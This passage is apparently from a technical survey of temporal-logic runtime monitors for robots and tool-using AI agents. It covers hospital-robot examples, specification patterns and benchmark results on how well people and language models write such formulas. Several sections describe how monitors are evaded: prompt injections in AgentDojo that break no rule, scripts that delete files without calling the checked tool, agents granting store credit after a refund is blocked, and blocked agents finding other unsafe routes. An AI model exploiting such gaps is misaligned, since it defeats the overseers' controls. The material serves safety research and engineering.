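The monitor allows the robot to enter the ward because one unit of charge remains and *empty* is false. At step 4, the monitor would have to block every option, because returning to the corridor, handing over the medicine and standing still all leave the robot away from the dock with an empty battery. The robot has to do one of the three, so it breaks the rule.

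The automaton doesn't prevent this, because the formula doesn't describe how batteries drain, so continuations in which *empty* never becomes true still count as possible. A shield computed from a model of the battery would have kept the robot out of the ward. A designer could also work out by hand that the trip, including the handover, takes five units, and forbid the robot from leaving the dock with fewer.

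Software agents probably reach fewer dead ends, because blocking a tool call usually leaves everything as it was. They can still get stuck when one rule requires an action that another forbids, like the agent that had to make a transfer after using up its limit.

### Actions that bypass the monitor

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails, calendar entries and search results that an agent's tools return. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from 22 language models and checked each tool call against their rules. Blocking the calls that broke a rule would have cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks the rules missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some distracted the agent from its task, and others planted text in its reply to the user. The other 18% used tool calls whose arguments were all legitimate values.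 None of these attacks broke a rule, so they succeeded even though the guarantee held.

General-purpose tools create another gap. If an agent can run scripts, it may delete a file from inside a script without calling the delete tool that the monitor checks. The monitor would have to inspect the operating system's file operations to catch this.

Checks can also come too late. Xiao and colleagues' monitor can withhold a tool's result from the agent, but this doesn't undo what the tool has already done. Some events are also beyond any monitor's control. A monitor can make the robot stop after a spill, but it can't enforce G ¬spill, because the robot doesn't cause every spill.

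### One wrong label in a hundred

Suppose a camera system labels each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it makes no errors in 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Accuracy per step | No error in 50 steps | No error in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% |

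If the 99% applies to each proposition separately, the hospital robot's six propositions give 300 opportunities for error in 50 steps, and the chance of no error falls to about 5%.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to models of the environment. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps of the model should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

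Real labelling errors are unlikely to be independent. With an error rate of 1% per step and runs of 50 steps, 99% of runs could be free of errors if the errors all occurred in the same badly lit runs, but only 50% would be if no run contained more than one error.

Many errors are harmless, and the automaton determines how long the others matter. If the camera reports a spill that isn't there, the robot stops for one step, and if it misses a real spill, the robot fails to stop once. But if the badge reader registers a badge by mistake, the badge rule's automaton moves to *scanned* and stays there, so the monitor will let the robot enter the ward from then on. If this mistake happens once per thousand steps on average, a robot that spends 100 steps in the pharmacy has about a 10% chance of being allowed into the ward without scanning.

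Redundant sensors help if their failures are independent. Two readers that each register a false badge once in 1,000 steps would both do so at the same step only once in a million steps. But if the rule requires both readers to register the badge, a real scan missed by either one can block the robot, so the monitor will wrongly block it more often.

### Safe plans and unsafe movements

Even when labels are correct at every step of a plan, they can omit what happens between steps. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models at three levels: translating safety rules into LTL, writing a high-level plan for a household task, and choosing detailed actions for a simulated robot. Programs compare the formulas with reference versions and check the plan and the robot's movements against the rules. The figures below come from an updated version of the paper with newer models.

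| Model | Formulas equivalent to the reference | Safe plans | Safe runs in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% |

DeepSeek V3.1 did best on formulas and plans, but only about a third of its runs were safe. The drop is only a rough measure of what a plan-level check misses, because the two tests used different plans. Zhan and colleagues checked plans for 91 tasks in VirtualHome and movements for 211 tasks in AI2-THOR, a more physically detailed simulator, and added hazards to many of the AI2-THOR scenes.

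Individual runs show more clearly how a safe plan can fail. In one, a plan to pick up a wine bottle and open an overhead cabinet broke no rule, but opening the cabinet with the bottle in hand caused a collision. Reversing the two actions might not have helped, because the open cabinet could have blocked the robot's way to the bottle.

Another rule required the robot to keep a lit candle at least half a metre from anything flammable. GPT-5 attempted 20 candle tasks five times each, and none of the 100 runs was both safe and successful. In one run, the program that steered the robot took it past a towel, because it was designed only to reach the destination. The researchers then added a check that put out the candle whenever the robot could see something flammable nearby. This worked when the object was in front of the robot, but most tasks still failed. Even with a correct formula, objects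 outside the camera's view didn't trigger the check, and the robot could still break other rules, such as those against collisions.

GPT-5's movements were safe in 86.4% of runs on short tasks and 10.3% on long ones. We would expect such a drop if risk accumulates with each step, although the long tasks were also of a different kind.

Zhan and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether runs were safe. It correctly labelled 95% of the safe runs but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either calling them safe or identifying the wrong danger. Letting agents revise their plans using feedback from the formal check raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 using feedback from the judge. The formal check had the advantage of reading the positions and states of objects from the simulator, whereas a robot in a real home would have to get them from its sensors.

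SENTINEL is a test and doesn't provide a guarantee, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each task five times and merged the runs into a tree of possible futures. A rule that holds "on every path" of this tree holds in those five runs, but a sixth run could still violate it.

### Can anyone specify harm?

No program can check whether a formula matches what its author meant. People and language models often mistranslate rules into formulas. Foreseeing every danger is hardest for systems that can do almost anything, such as general-purpose assistants.

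Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, nevertheless argue that AI safety should rest on conditional guarantees. The systems they call "guaranteed safe" have a specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. The world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" in its everyday sense, so their specifications can include liveness properties.

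An LTL monitor has a specification and a simple verifier but almost no world model, so it let the robot enter the ward with one unit of battery.

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for systems that could do serious damage. Testers may miss a failure, and their results apply only to conditions similar to those they tested. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but a bridge's purpose is much easier to specify than harmless behaviour.

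"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Rules in English that an AI system interprets are at level 2. Hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as the hospital robot's, are at level 3. At level 4, the rules are still logical formulas, but neural networks determine when a concept applies, much as a language model judges whether *harmful* is true. Level 7 would cover everything people might want in every context.

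Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed model of the world, because the same advice can help one person and hurt another. Proving only that it never gives advice it believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Designers can replace "harm" with something measurable, but a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so when a capable system searches for ways to satisfy it. A planner that tries again after each blocked action is already doing a simple search of this kind, and Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which blocked agents found other unsafe routes.

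They reply, in part, that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't specific to theirs. This is largely true, but the specification is still hard to write, and a guarantee depends on it more than a test with human judges does.

Another reply is that AI systems can help by proposing specifications, criticizing them and finding cases that one candidate allows and another forbids. This is promising for LTL because a program can already search for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates another. A person then only has to decide whether that trace should be allowed.

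Designers can also choose a rule stricter than the one they need. Schneider's analysis supports this, since a monitor that enforces the stricter rule also enforces the weaker one. But the stricter rule may forbid harmless behaviour, and in the extreme case it forbids all behaviour.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. No one can formally define what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, but "the car doesn't hit pedestrians" can be stated in terms of positions and distances. A monitor in the car still has to get those positions from the camera.

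A related objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that if AI systems become able to carry out dangerous plans reliably, accurate models of the world must be possible. People might still be unable to inspect those models, and they accept that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or interpretability. They propose modelling a range of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. A hospital robot that had to allow for a visitor stepping in any direction would be safer, but it would move very slowly in a crowded corridor.

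The proposal is most convincing for narrow tasks. Its examples include a DNA synthesizer that provably can't produce certain pathogens and a computer that no one can log in to without the right credentials. For self-driving cars, the proposal includes monitoring the assumptions as well as the rules. If the car detects that its surroundings no longer match the world model, it switches to a backup system with fewer rules and weaker assumptions. A hospital robot could similarly return to its dock as soon as its battery drains faster than the model predicts.

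## Why does a new environment need a new specification?

Suppose a second hospital buys the delivery robot and copies its rules. Whether they still work depends on four parts of the specification:

- the temporal pattern, which is the formula with its propositions left blank
- the vocabulary, which is the set of propositions that fill the blanks
- the labelling function, which determines when each proposition is true
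- the assumptions about how the environment behaves

Each part can fail separately. The table takes the spill rule, G(spill → X stop), from one hospital to the other.

| Part | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal pattern | G(… → X …) | the same |
| Vocabulary | *spill*, *stop* | also needs a proposition for broken glass |
| Labelling function | the camera recognizes spills on matt floors | reflections on polished floors look like spills |
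| Assumptions | the robot can stop within one step | on the ramps it needs two |

An engineer can copy the formula in seconds, but must then add a proposition, retest the camera and limit the robot's speed on the ramps.

### Patterns carry over

People use few temporal patterns when they write specifications. For *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, covering systems such as avionics, databases and communication protocols. Of these, 511 (92%) matched one of eight patterns. Three patterns made up about 80% of the sample: response ("whenever p, eventually q"), universality ("always p") and absence ("never p"). The hospital robot's rules all fit the eight patterns. The badge rule is a precedence pattern, the delivery rule is a response pattern, and the spill rule is a variant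 of response in which q must come at the next step.

The 92% figure is a little high. The researchers matched the specifications to patterns themselves, and they, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the specifications. They also counted about ten clearly wrong formulas as matches because the intended meaning fitted a pattern. However, the three most common patterns were the same, in the same order, in the outsiders' specifications.

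*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) catalogues 22 patterns for mobile robots. The blanks take three kinds of proposition: a robot is in a location, a condition holds, or a robot performs an action. The researchers tried the patterns on five scenarios, which they had devised with two robotics companies and set in places including a supermarket, a hospital and a university building. All five used the pattern G(p → q). In the supermarket, p meant that a person was at the water shelf, and q meant that the robot helped that person restock it. In a shop at night, p meant that an intruder was present, and q meant that the robot reported the intruder.

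The catalogue could express 370 of 436 requirements from existing robot applications and 1,154 of 1,251 formal specifications, though the second figure partly reflects additions the researchers made along the way. Only 424 of the 1,216 formulas in the largest set of specifications matched the original catalogue directly. Most of the other matches were new variants of its patterns, simple statements about the starting state, or formulas the researchers had rewritten.

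People can disagree about which pattern to use even when a suitable one is available. Two of the researchers independently chose patterns for each requirement. They chose the same patterns, and neither found the wording ambiguous, for only 112 of the 370 requirements that the patterns could express.

### One sentence, 48 formulas

One rule in Dwyer and colleagues' collection requires that a server that requests registration is eventually registered. Its formula has the form G(requested → F registered), with an index for the server. A note beside it reads "this is replicated for all modeled servers", so each server needs its own copy of the formula, though the pattern stays the same.

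The number of copies grows faster when a rule relates two kinds of object. "Keep liquids away from electronics" is an absence pattern, G ¬…, but LTL has no variable that stands for "any liquid", so each pair of container and device needs its own formula. A room with 8 containers and 6 devices needs 8 × 6 = 48 formulas, such as G ¬near(cup, laptop) and G ¬near(jug, printer). Adding two containers and three devices raises the total to 10 × 9 = 90.

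The monitor can easily handle all 90 formulas because they combine into one automaton with two states, *unbroken* and *broken*. Keeping the list of objects complete is harder, because the list goes out of date as soon as a visitor puts a phone on the table.

A designer can avoid the list by using a single proposition, *liquid_near_device*. The formula G ¬liquid_near_device then stays the same in every room, but the labelling function has to find every liquid and every device in each new room from the camera's images.

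### Templates over types

A program can also write the formulas from a template. Zhan and colleagues use this one in SENTINEL, their safety test for household robots:

G ¬next_to(LIQUID, SOPHISTICATED_ELECTRONICS)

The words in capitals are types. One expert assigned types to categories of objects, and another checked the assignments. For example, water and oil are liquids, computers and televisions are sophisticated electronics, and ovens and stoves are dangerous appliances. Four experts in simulation and temporal logic then wrote the templates. For each new scene, a program reads the list of objects, looks up their types and substitutes the relevant objects into each template. It can produce the 48 formulas or the 90 without further work by the experts.

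This works in any simulator that supplies a list of objects with their properties. A hospital would have to make that list and keep it current. Mistakes in it could be dangerous, because each template applies to every object of a given type. Another of Zhan and colleagues' templates requires any dangerous appliance that is on to be off eventually. That is right for an oven, but if someone gave a patient's ventilator the same type, the monitor would not let the robot end its session until the ventilator was off.

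Substituting every object also works better for prohibitions than for requirements. One template forbids opening an oven that is on unless the oven mitts are in use. In a kitchen with two pairs of mitts, substituting each pair would give two formulas, and the robot could open the oven only while both pairs were in use. The designer wants at least one pair in use, so the program would have to join the objects with "or".

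A generally worded rule may still not be useful elsewhere. In *SafeMind* (2025), a language model rewrote descriptions of dangerous tasks as English constraints that mention no particular objects. Constraints drawn from risky instructions worked reasonably well on tasks with risky surroundings, and vice versa, but both kinds did worse on tasks where the danger lay in the order of steps. Constraints about order worked well on those tasks and poorly on the others.

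### What "away from" means

The template also needs a definition of "away from". Recent work on household robots contains at least four versions of the liquids rule. *LEASH* (2026) gives a robot's planner and its safety checks a list of rules in English, two of which concern liquids. *IS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of household tasks, words the rule as an instruction about the order of steps. The formulas for these three rules are one possible translation.

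| Source | Rule | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | do not put liquid next to electronics | G ¬next_to(liquid, device) | carrying an open cup high above a laptop |
| *LEASH* | keep electrical devices out of liquids and protect moisture-sensitive objects from spills | G ¬(in(device, liquid) ∨ spilled_on(liquid, device)) | carrying an open cup over a laptop, as long as nothing spills |
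| *LEASH* | do not carry open containers of liquid over moisture-sensitive objects | G ¬(carried(cup) ∧ open(cup) ∧ over(cup, device)) | leaving an open cup beside a laptop |
| *IS-Bench* | move electrical devices away from the water source before using or pouring water | ¬pour W moved | putting the device back before the second pour |

The last row also differs from the others in its temporal pattern, which shows that the pattern itself may have to change if the robot can't comply with the first version. In a small ward, for example, every bedside table may hold both a water jug and a heart monitor. If "next to" means within half a metre, the room already violates Zhan and colleagues' version when the robot arrives, and no action can repair an invariant broken at the first step.

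None of the four rules fully defines a liquid hazard. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, point out that an empty cup and a cup of water require different motions near electronics. They cite physical experiments in which a safety filter restricted a robot arm differently depending on whether it was carrying a dry sponge or a cup of water. To make this distinction in LTL, a designer needs a proposition such as *full(cup)* for every container, and the robot needs a way to tell whether an opaque mug is full.

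### Labels and assumptions

A labelling function that works in one building may fail in another even if the propositions are identical. Zhan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the simulator supplies the labels and using only propositions that current simulators can support faithfully. A real robot has to infer the labels from its sensors. Tsai and colleagues describe 30 trials of CORE, a system that infers safety boundaries from a four-legged robot's camera images. The failures came from misunderstanding the scene or putting a boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct one. The trials were few, but they suggest that enforcing a boundary is easier than inferring the right one.

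Some labels also depend on what happened earlier. A rule might let the robot reuse a tool only after cleaning it. Tsai and colleagues note that such a rule can fail if the robot counts an interrupted cleaning as finished or confuses two similar tools. Their example is a dark cloth with washable paint on it. The paint doesn't show when the cloth is folded, so the robot may have to rely solely on a record marked "cleaned".

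Assumptions are the easiest part to overlook, because they often don't appear in the formula. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulator for robots in homes with connected devices, discusses an older smart-home rule that the water valve must close if the leak sensor is wet. In *HomeLoop*'s spill tasks, spilled water has wet the sensor, and the agent fails if it closes the valve. The pattern, the proposition and its label are all correct, but the rule depends on the assumption that a wet sensor means a leaking pipe. Closing the valve is also wrong in *HomeLoop*'s faulty-sensor tasks, but there the label is wrong.

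In another example, from Tsai and colleagues, a robot moves a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot never breaks the rule that its arm must not touch the pitcher, but the pitcher still falls off the table. The rule's author had assumed that objects move only when the robot touches them.

Numbers in rules can also depend on unstated assumptions about the environment. The hospital robot that needs five units of battery for a delivery would need more in a building with a longer corridor. SafeTap's assumption about how quickly the slope can change might not hold on stairs.

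### The Safety Chip's vocabulary

Yang and colleagues designed the Safety Chip as a module that developers can plug into existing robot agents. The monitor is general enough for this, but its vocabulary must fit the robot's surroundings. The system builds all its propositions from seven predicates: *agent_at*, *is_switchedon*, *is_open*, *is_grabbed*, *is_touched*, *is_on* and *is_in*. The first five each apply to one object or place, and the last two relate two of them.

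The simulated homes had 105 objects on average. Applying every predicate to every object or ordered pair would give 5 × 105 + 2 × 105 × 104 = 22,365 propositions. Most would be useless, such as the proposition that the fridge is in the salmon. The ten bookshelf rules used only 12 propositions. Even the full set has no proposition about distance or about what a cup contains, so the closest a designer could get to the liquids rule is to forbid putting a cup on or in a device.

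The labels came from the simulator in the first experiments and partly from a prior scan of the room in the real-robot test. Yang and colleagues say the system can detect any violation in advance, assuming "perfect truth value functions and transition model". They leave learned labelling functions and an open vocabulary to future work.

*LogicGuard* (2025) depends on its environment in the same way. A function reduces the full state of the environment to a set of yes-or-no facts, and experts write the safety rules in terms of those facts. A language model also proposes new LTL rules after reviewing recorded runs, but these only make the robot more efficient.

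### ContrAgent and its libraries

This problem is easier for agents that call tools, because a program can read the name and arguments of each call exactly. Xiao and colleagues use this in ContrAgent. Two of the three researchers, Xiao and Liu, have a commercial interest in the results, because they are affiliated with the company Sponsio Labs and ContrAgent's code began as a version of its open-source monitoring software.

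ContrAgent has a fixed set of 22 predicates with parameters to fill in. `Call(T)` is true when the agent calls tool T, `ArgHas(T, f, p)` when argument f of that tool matches the text pattern p, and `Perm(Q)` when the caller holds the permissions Q. The same predicates work for a bank or a hotel, but the tool and argument names filled into them have to change. A rule about `Call(issue_refund)` has no effect in a shop whose refund tool is called `return_payment`.

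ContrAgent translates English rules by way of placeholders, much as the Safety Chip does, and then translates each formula back into English for a person to review. The finished rule is a contract, with one formula for the assumption and one for the guarantee. The assumption can use only predicates that the environment controls, such as tool results and permissions. During a session, each contract has one of three values:

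- *idle*: the assumption is permanently violated
- *fail*: the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not
- *active*: neither has happened

This separation lets ContrAgent report when an assumption stops holding in a new environment, but only if someone has written that assumption down.

A library of contracts works with any language model that uses the same tools. Xiao and colleagues tested one on recorded runs of 23 models from SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains. The library wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models, and 4.5% for the worst, Llama 3.1 8B. Most of these models are old, but that matters little because the check doesn't use the model.

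The share of unsafe runs that the library caught varied much more, from 54.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for GPT-5 and o1. The two 100% figures are based on only 14 and 3 unsafe runs. A contract's verdict on a trace doesn't depend on which model produced it, but models misbehave in different ways, so a library can catch a larger share of one model's violations than another's.

A new domain needs a new library of contracts. Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts for each of the seven SOPBench domains from its published procedures, and the monitor evaluated between 38 and 65 contracts per call. Their rules for AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions, also depended on which recipients and other targets were legitimate for each task. The researchers took this information from the benchmark's reference solutions and its default environment. A company deploying an agent would have no reference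 solution for a customer's new task.

The clearest limit appears in τ²-bench, where agents serve retail, airline and telecom customers under written policies. ContrAgent's library contains 37 policy rules, and a program can check all of them from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. Xiao and colleagues left out rules that need facts from the company's database. For example, a rule that only the owner of an order may cancel it could need the database if the call contains the order number but not the owner. Agent-C can look up such facts, but someone has to write the lookup for each database.

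One rule, that an agent may not write to the user and call a tool in the same turn, applied to all three τ²-bench domains. It transfers because it concerns only the form of the agent's output, not flights or phone plans. Claude 3.7 broke it in 97–99% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful, which also shows that a safety score can depend heavily on a single rule.

### How much has to be written again

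Each environment needs its own specification, but not every formula in it has to be new. If only the language model changes, a tool-calling agent can keep its entire library of formulas. If a simulated home has a different list of typed objects, a program can regenerate the formulas. For a new set of tools, the blanks in the formulas must be filled with new names. For a new business, someone usually has to read its policies and add rules.

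A robot in a real building needs the most work. Someone has to list the objects and assign them types, define "next to" for that building, test the labels and check the assumptions. Writing the LTL is probably a small part of this work. Dantas and colleagues conclude that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe, and better templates alone wouldn't remove it.

### Gaps that nothing reports

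Some mismatches are easy to notice because the task fails and somebody investigates. Suppose someone copies the ten bookshelf rules to a home with no coffee machine. One rule forbids picking up the book before the coffee machine is on, so the robot can never pick up the book. If the home has a coffee machine but no television, the robot can shelve the book but can never end its session.

Other mismatches go undetected. Another of the ten rules is "never pick up phone". If the new home has two phones and the vocabulary lists only one, the robot can pick up the other without breaking any formula. The same happens in the room with 48 liquids formulas when a nurse brings in a ninth container. No proposition covers that container, so if the robot puts it on the printer, all 48 formulas remain true and the monitor's log looks the same as it would for a safe run.

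New tools create the same gap. Suppose a shop's agent must check the policy before issuing a refund, and the shop adds a tool that gives customers store credit. The rule names only the refund tool, so the agent can give credit without checking the policy. An agent might well try this after a refund is blocked.

A changed layout can make the monitor enforce the wrong rule. Suppose builders swap the ward and a storeroom, and no one updates the robot's map. The monitor will require a badge scan before the robot enters the storeroom but will let it enter the ward without one.

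Xiao and colleagues measured how large such gaps can be. Their library caught 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs. Correcting the most influential label, which records whether the agent's main action succeeded, raised this only to 75.4%. They conclude that the library missed the remaining quarter because the contracts didn't cover the behaviour, not because the labels were wrong. They could count these misses because the benchmark had already marked the runs as unsafe, but in ordinary use the monitor would have let them through without a warning.

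Designers can make some gaps visible by blocking whatever the specification doesn't mention. Tsai and colleagues recommend a similar default for missing evidence, in which a restriction stays in force while the robot checks again or asks a person. Blocking unmentioned items is simple for software agents, because a program can compare the agent's list of tools with the library at the start of every session. A robot first has to notice that an object is unfamiliar. If its camera software always picks the closest known category, it may label a flask of coffee as a vase, and the liquids rule won't apply.

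## How reliably can people and language models write the formulas?

A monitor enforces a formula as written, even if the formula's author meant something else. People who know LTL get a surprising share of short formulas wrong. Language models make mistakes too, often of the same kinds.

### How often people get formulas wrong

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students and researchers with questions about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants translated English sentences into formulas and formulas into English, and judged whether particular traces satisfied a formula. A follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues), tested more groups, three of them on LTLf.

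| Group | People | Formulas written wrongly | Formulas described wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers who had used LTL, 2021 | 29 | 28% | 15% |
| Logic students thinking aloud, 2022 | 11 | 47% | 24% |
| LTLf students, 2023 | 22 | 21% | 16% |
| LTLf students, 2024 | 18 | 25% | 16% |
| People at an LTLf symposium and their colleagues, 2023 | 24 | 34% | 20% |
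| Engineering students before a lecture on LTL, 2022 | 31 | 66% | 48% |
| The same course after the lecture | 24 | 63% | 39% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the questions differed. The symposium figure may also understate people's ability a little, because the organisers asked participants to finish in 15 minutes and only eleven of them said they knew LTLf specifically. But the sentences were much simpler than most real policies, and participants didn't have to choose propositions or think about sensors.

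The most common mistake in the first study was leaving out a G. If someone writes the hospital robot's spill rule as spill → X stop instead of G(spill → X stop), the rule applies only to the first step. The robot starts at its dock with no spill in sight, so the formula is permanently satisfied, and the monitor won't stop the robot from driving through later spills.

Another common mistake concerns "exactly once". Fourteen people in the follow-up, some of them from the symposium, translated "Red is on exactly once" as F(red ∧ X G ¬red). Suppose a hospital used the same shape for a dose of medicine:

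- F(dose ∧ X G ¬dose) requires a last dose with no more after it, but allows any number of doses before it.
- ¬dose U (dose ∧ ¬X F dose) requires a first dose with no more after it, which is what the hospital wants.

Some of the answers marked wrong were reasonable. For "Blue will turn on", the researchers expected F blue, but some students wrote that blue is off now and comes on later. Eighteen of the 2021 students' formulas matched an unintended reading of this kind. Training in LTL would not prevent such mismatches, because the English allows both meanings.

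### The pie and the fish

The pie rule from the Safety Chip paper shows how a formula can look right and still be wrong. Yang and colleagues turn "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" into:

¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer)

Unlike W, U requires the robot to freeze the fish at some point. Here is how the two compare on four things the robot might do:

| What the robot does | With W | With U |
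|---|---|---|
| freezes the fish, then picks up the pie | satisfied | satisfied |
| freezes the fish and leaves the pie | satisfied | satisfied |
| picks up the pie first | violated | violated |
| touches neither | satisfied | **violated** |

The two versions differ only in the last row, the case a tester is most likely to skip because nothing happens in it. Under the U version, a robot asked only to make the bed can't end its session until it has gone to the kitchen and frozen the fish, and in a home with no fish, it can never end the session.

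The illustration's instruction also mentions a fridge, while its formula mentions a freezer. If the home has both, the formula still forbids the robot from touching the pie after it puts the fish in the fridge as instructed. Both problems may just be mistakes in the figure, since the prompts that Yang and colleagues actually used for ordering rules contain W.

People very often confuse the two operators. Half of the 2021 logic students and nine of the eleven who thought aloud took U for weak until, as did two of the researchers. Some people also believed that φ has to become false when ψ becomes true. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a talk on teaching LTL, uses this second confusion as a quiz question. One of its examples is "not(cookie) until homework-done", which, read as LTL, also obliges the child to finish the homework. A parent might well want that,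 but the word "until" doesn't make this clear, so somebody has to ask.

### What automatic checks can catch

A program can find some bad formulas without knowing what the author meant. It does this by searching for traces, or in the last case for a strategy:

| Check | What the program looks for | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | a trace that satisfies the formula | G(report ∧ X ¬report) |
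| Triviality | a trace that violates the formula | G(pick → F pick) |
| Vacuity | a satisfying trace in which the trigger occurs | G(lamp → X(¬lamp ∧ X lamp)) |
| Conflict | a trace that satisfies all the rules together | F ward with G ¬ward |
| Realisability | a strategy that works whatever the environment does | F(blue ∧ green), if the two regions don't overlap |

If the search fails, something is wrong with the rule. Two people in the finite-trace study wrote formulas like the first one to express "on, off, on, off". The first formula is contradictory because it requires *report* to be true at every step and also false at the next. A translator could produce the second formula by filling both blanks of the delivery rule with the same proposition. That formula is always true because "eventually" includes the present.

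The third formula is meant to make a warning lamp flash on, off, and on again. It works on infinite traces, but it requires every flash to be followed by another two steps later, so a finite trace can't contain any. The formula isn't trivial, and it isn't contradictory either, because a trace in which the lamp never comes on satisfies it. But a monitor that enforced it would prevent the robot from ever turning on the lamp. Several people in the follow-up study described a formula of this shape about a red light without noticing that it prevents the light from ever coming on.

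These checks are worth running even for experts. A trace that begins with the red light off satisfies G(red) U ¬red, because U allows its second part to hold immediately. *Little Tricky Logic* describes the formula as unsatisfiable, an error that a program would have caught in milliseconds by finding such a trace.

Checking whether a formula is realisable requires a model of the environment. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns English instructions into controllers for a vehicle moving among coloured regions. The researchers discarded formulas such as F(blue ∧ green) because no position on their map is in both regions. Their software found a controller that works from at least some starting positions for 97.3% of the correctly translated instructions it supported. For the rest, it found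 no starting position from which the vehicle was sure to succeed, at least in the simplified model of its movements.

The pie formula passes all of these checks in a home with a fish and a freezer. Its logic has no defect, but it doesn't express what the speaker asked for.

### How a language model translates a rule

The Safety Chip replaces the names in a sentence with letters before translating it, a method that comes from Lang2LTL, an earlier system for robot commands. Researchers call this replacement *lifting*, and they call tying the letters to the robot's own objects *grounding*.

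The lifted sentence is the same in every building, so a model that has learned to translate "turn on A before picking up B" can translate instructions about new objects, such as kettles or ladders, without further examples.

The separation also helps locate errors. The model can miss a phrase that refers to an object, or get the logic wrong, for example by using U instead of W. The program can match a phrase to the wrong object, such as the freezer instead of the fridge.

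Translating each rule separately, as the Safety Chip does, is important because language models translate less accurately as formulas get more complicated.

### Accuracy falls as formulas get more complex

Bayat and colleagues measured this decline. They generated random formulas, removed contradictions, trivial formulas and duplicates, and used a program to turn each remaining formula into stiff English with fixed phrases. Three language models then paraphrased the English. The resulting dataset had 1,475 formulas, including 578 that were rewritten versions of others. Each formula had four wordings, for a total of 5,900 sentences. The tested models had to translate every sentence back into LTL. An answer counted as correct if it was semantically equivalent to the original formula, meaning that the same traces satisfy both.

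To test whether two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent, a program searches for a trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, even if they are written differently.

The last column below gives results on 42 requirements from VLTL, an older benchmark with simpler formulas.

| Model | Random formulas, no examples in prompt | Random formulas, six examples | VLTL requirements, six examples |
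|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% | 73.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% | 69.1% |

Bayat and colleagues then fitted a regression to find out what makes a formula hard to translate correctly. With the other measures held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in the size of the formula's automaton cut the odds of a correct translation by more than half. The same increase in the length of the shortest equivalent formula in the benchmark cut the odds by about a third, and the same increase in the nesting of temporal operators cut them by about a quarter. The length of the English sentence made little difference for most models, and neither did the length of the particular formula it came from. A long rule with a simple meaning therefore tends to be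 easier to translate than a short rule with a complicated one.

Average scores on random formulas probably understate how well these models translate ordinary safety rules one at a time. The random formulas have up to 80 symbols, while most real rules, such as "never pick up the phone", fit a few simple patterns.

The scores also depend on how well the English is written. Bayat and colleagues inspected the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and eventually rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases. The rewriting raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points, so many of the errors attributed to the models came from faulty paraphrases.

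Some may remain. One example in the prompt translates "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" as prop_1 → G prop_2, which applies only if prop_1 is true at the first step. Many people would read the sentence as a rule for every step and write G(prop_1 → G prop_2), but a model that wrote this would be marked wrong. The students in *Little Tricky Logic* lost marks for leaving out this outer G.

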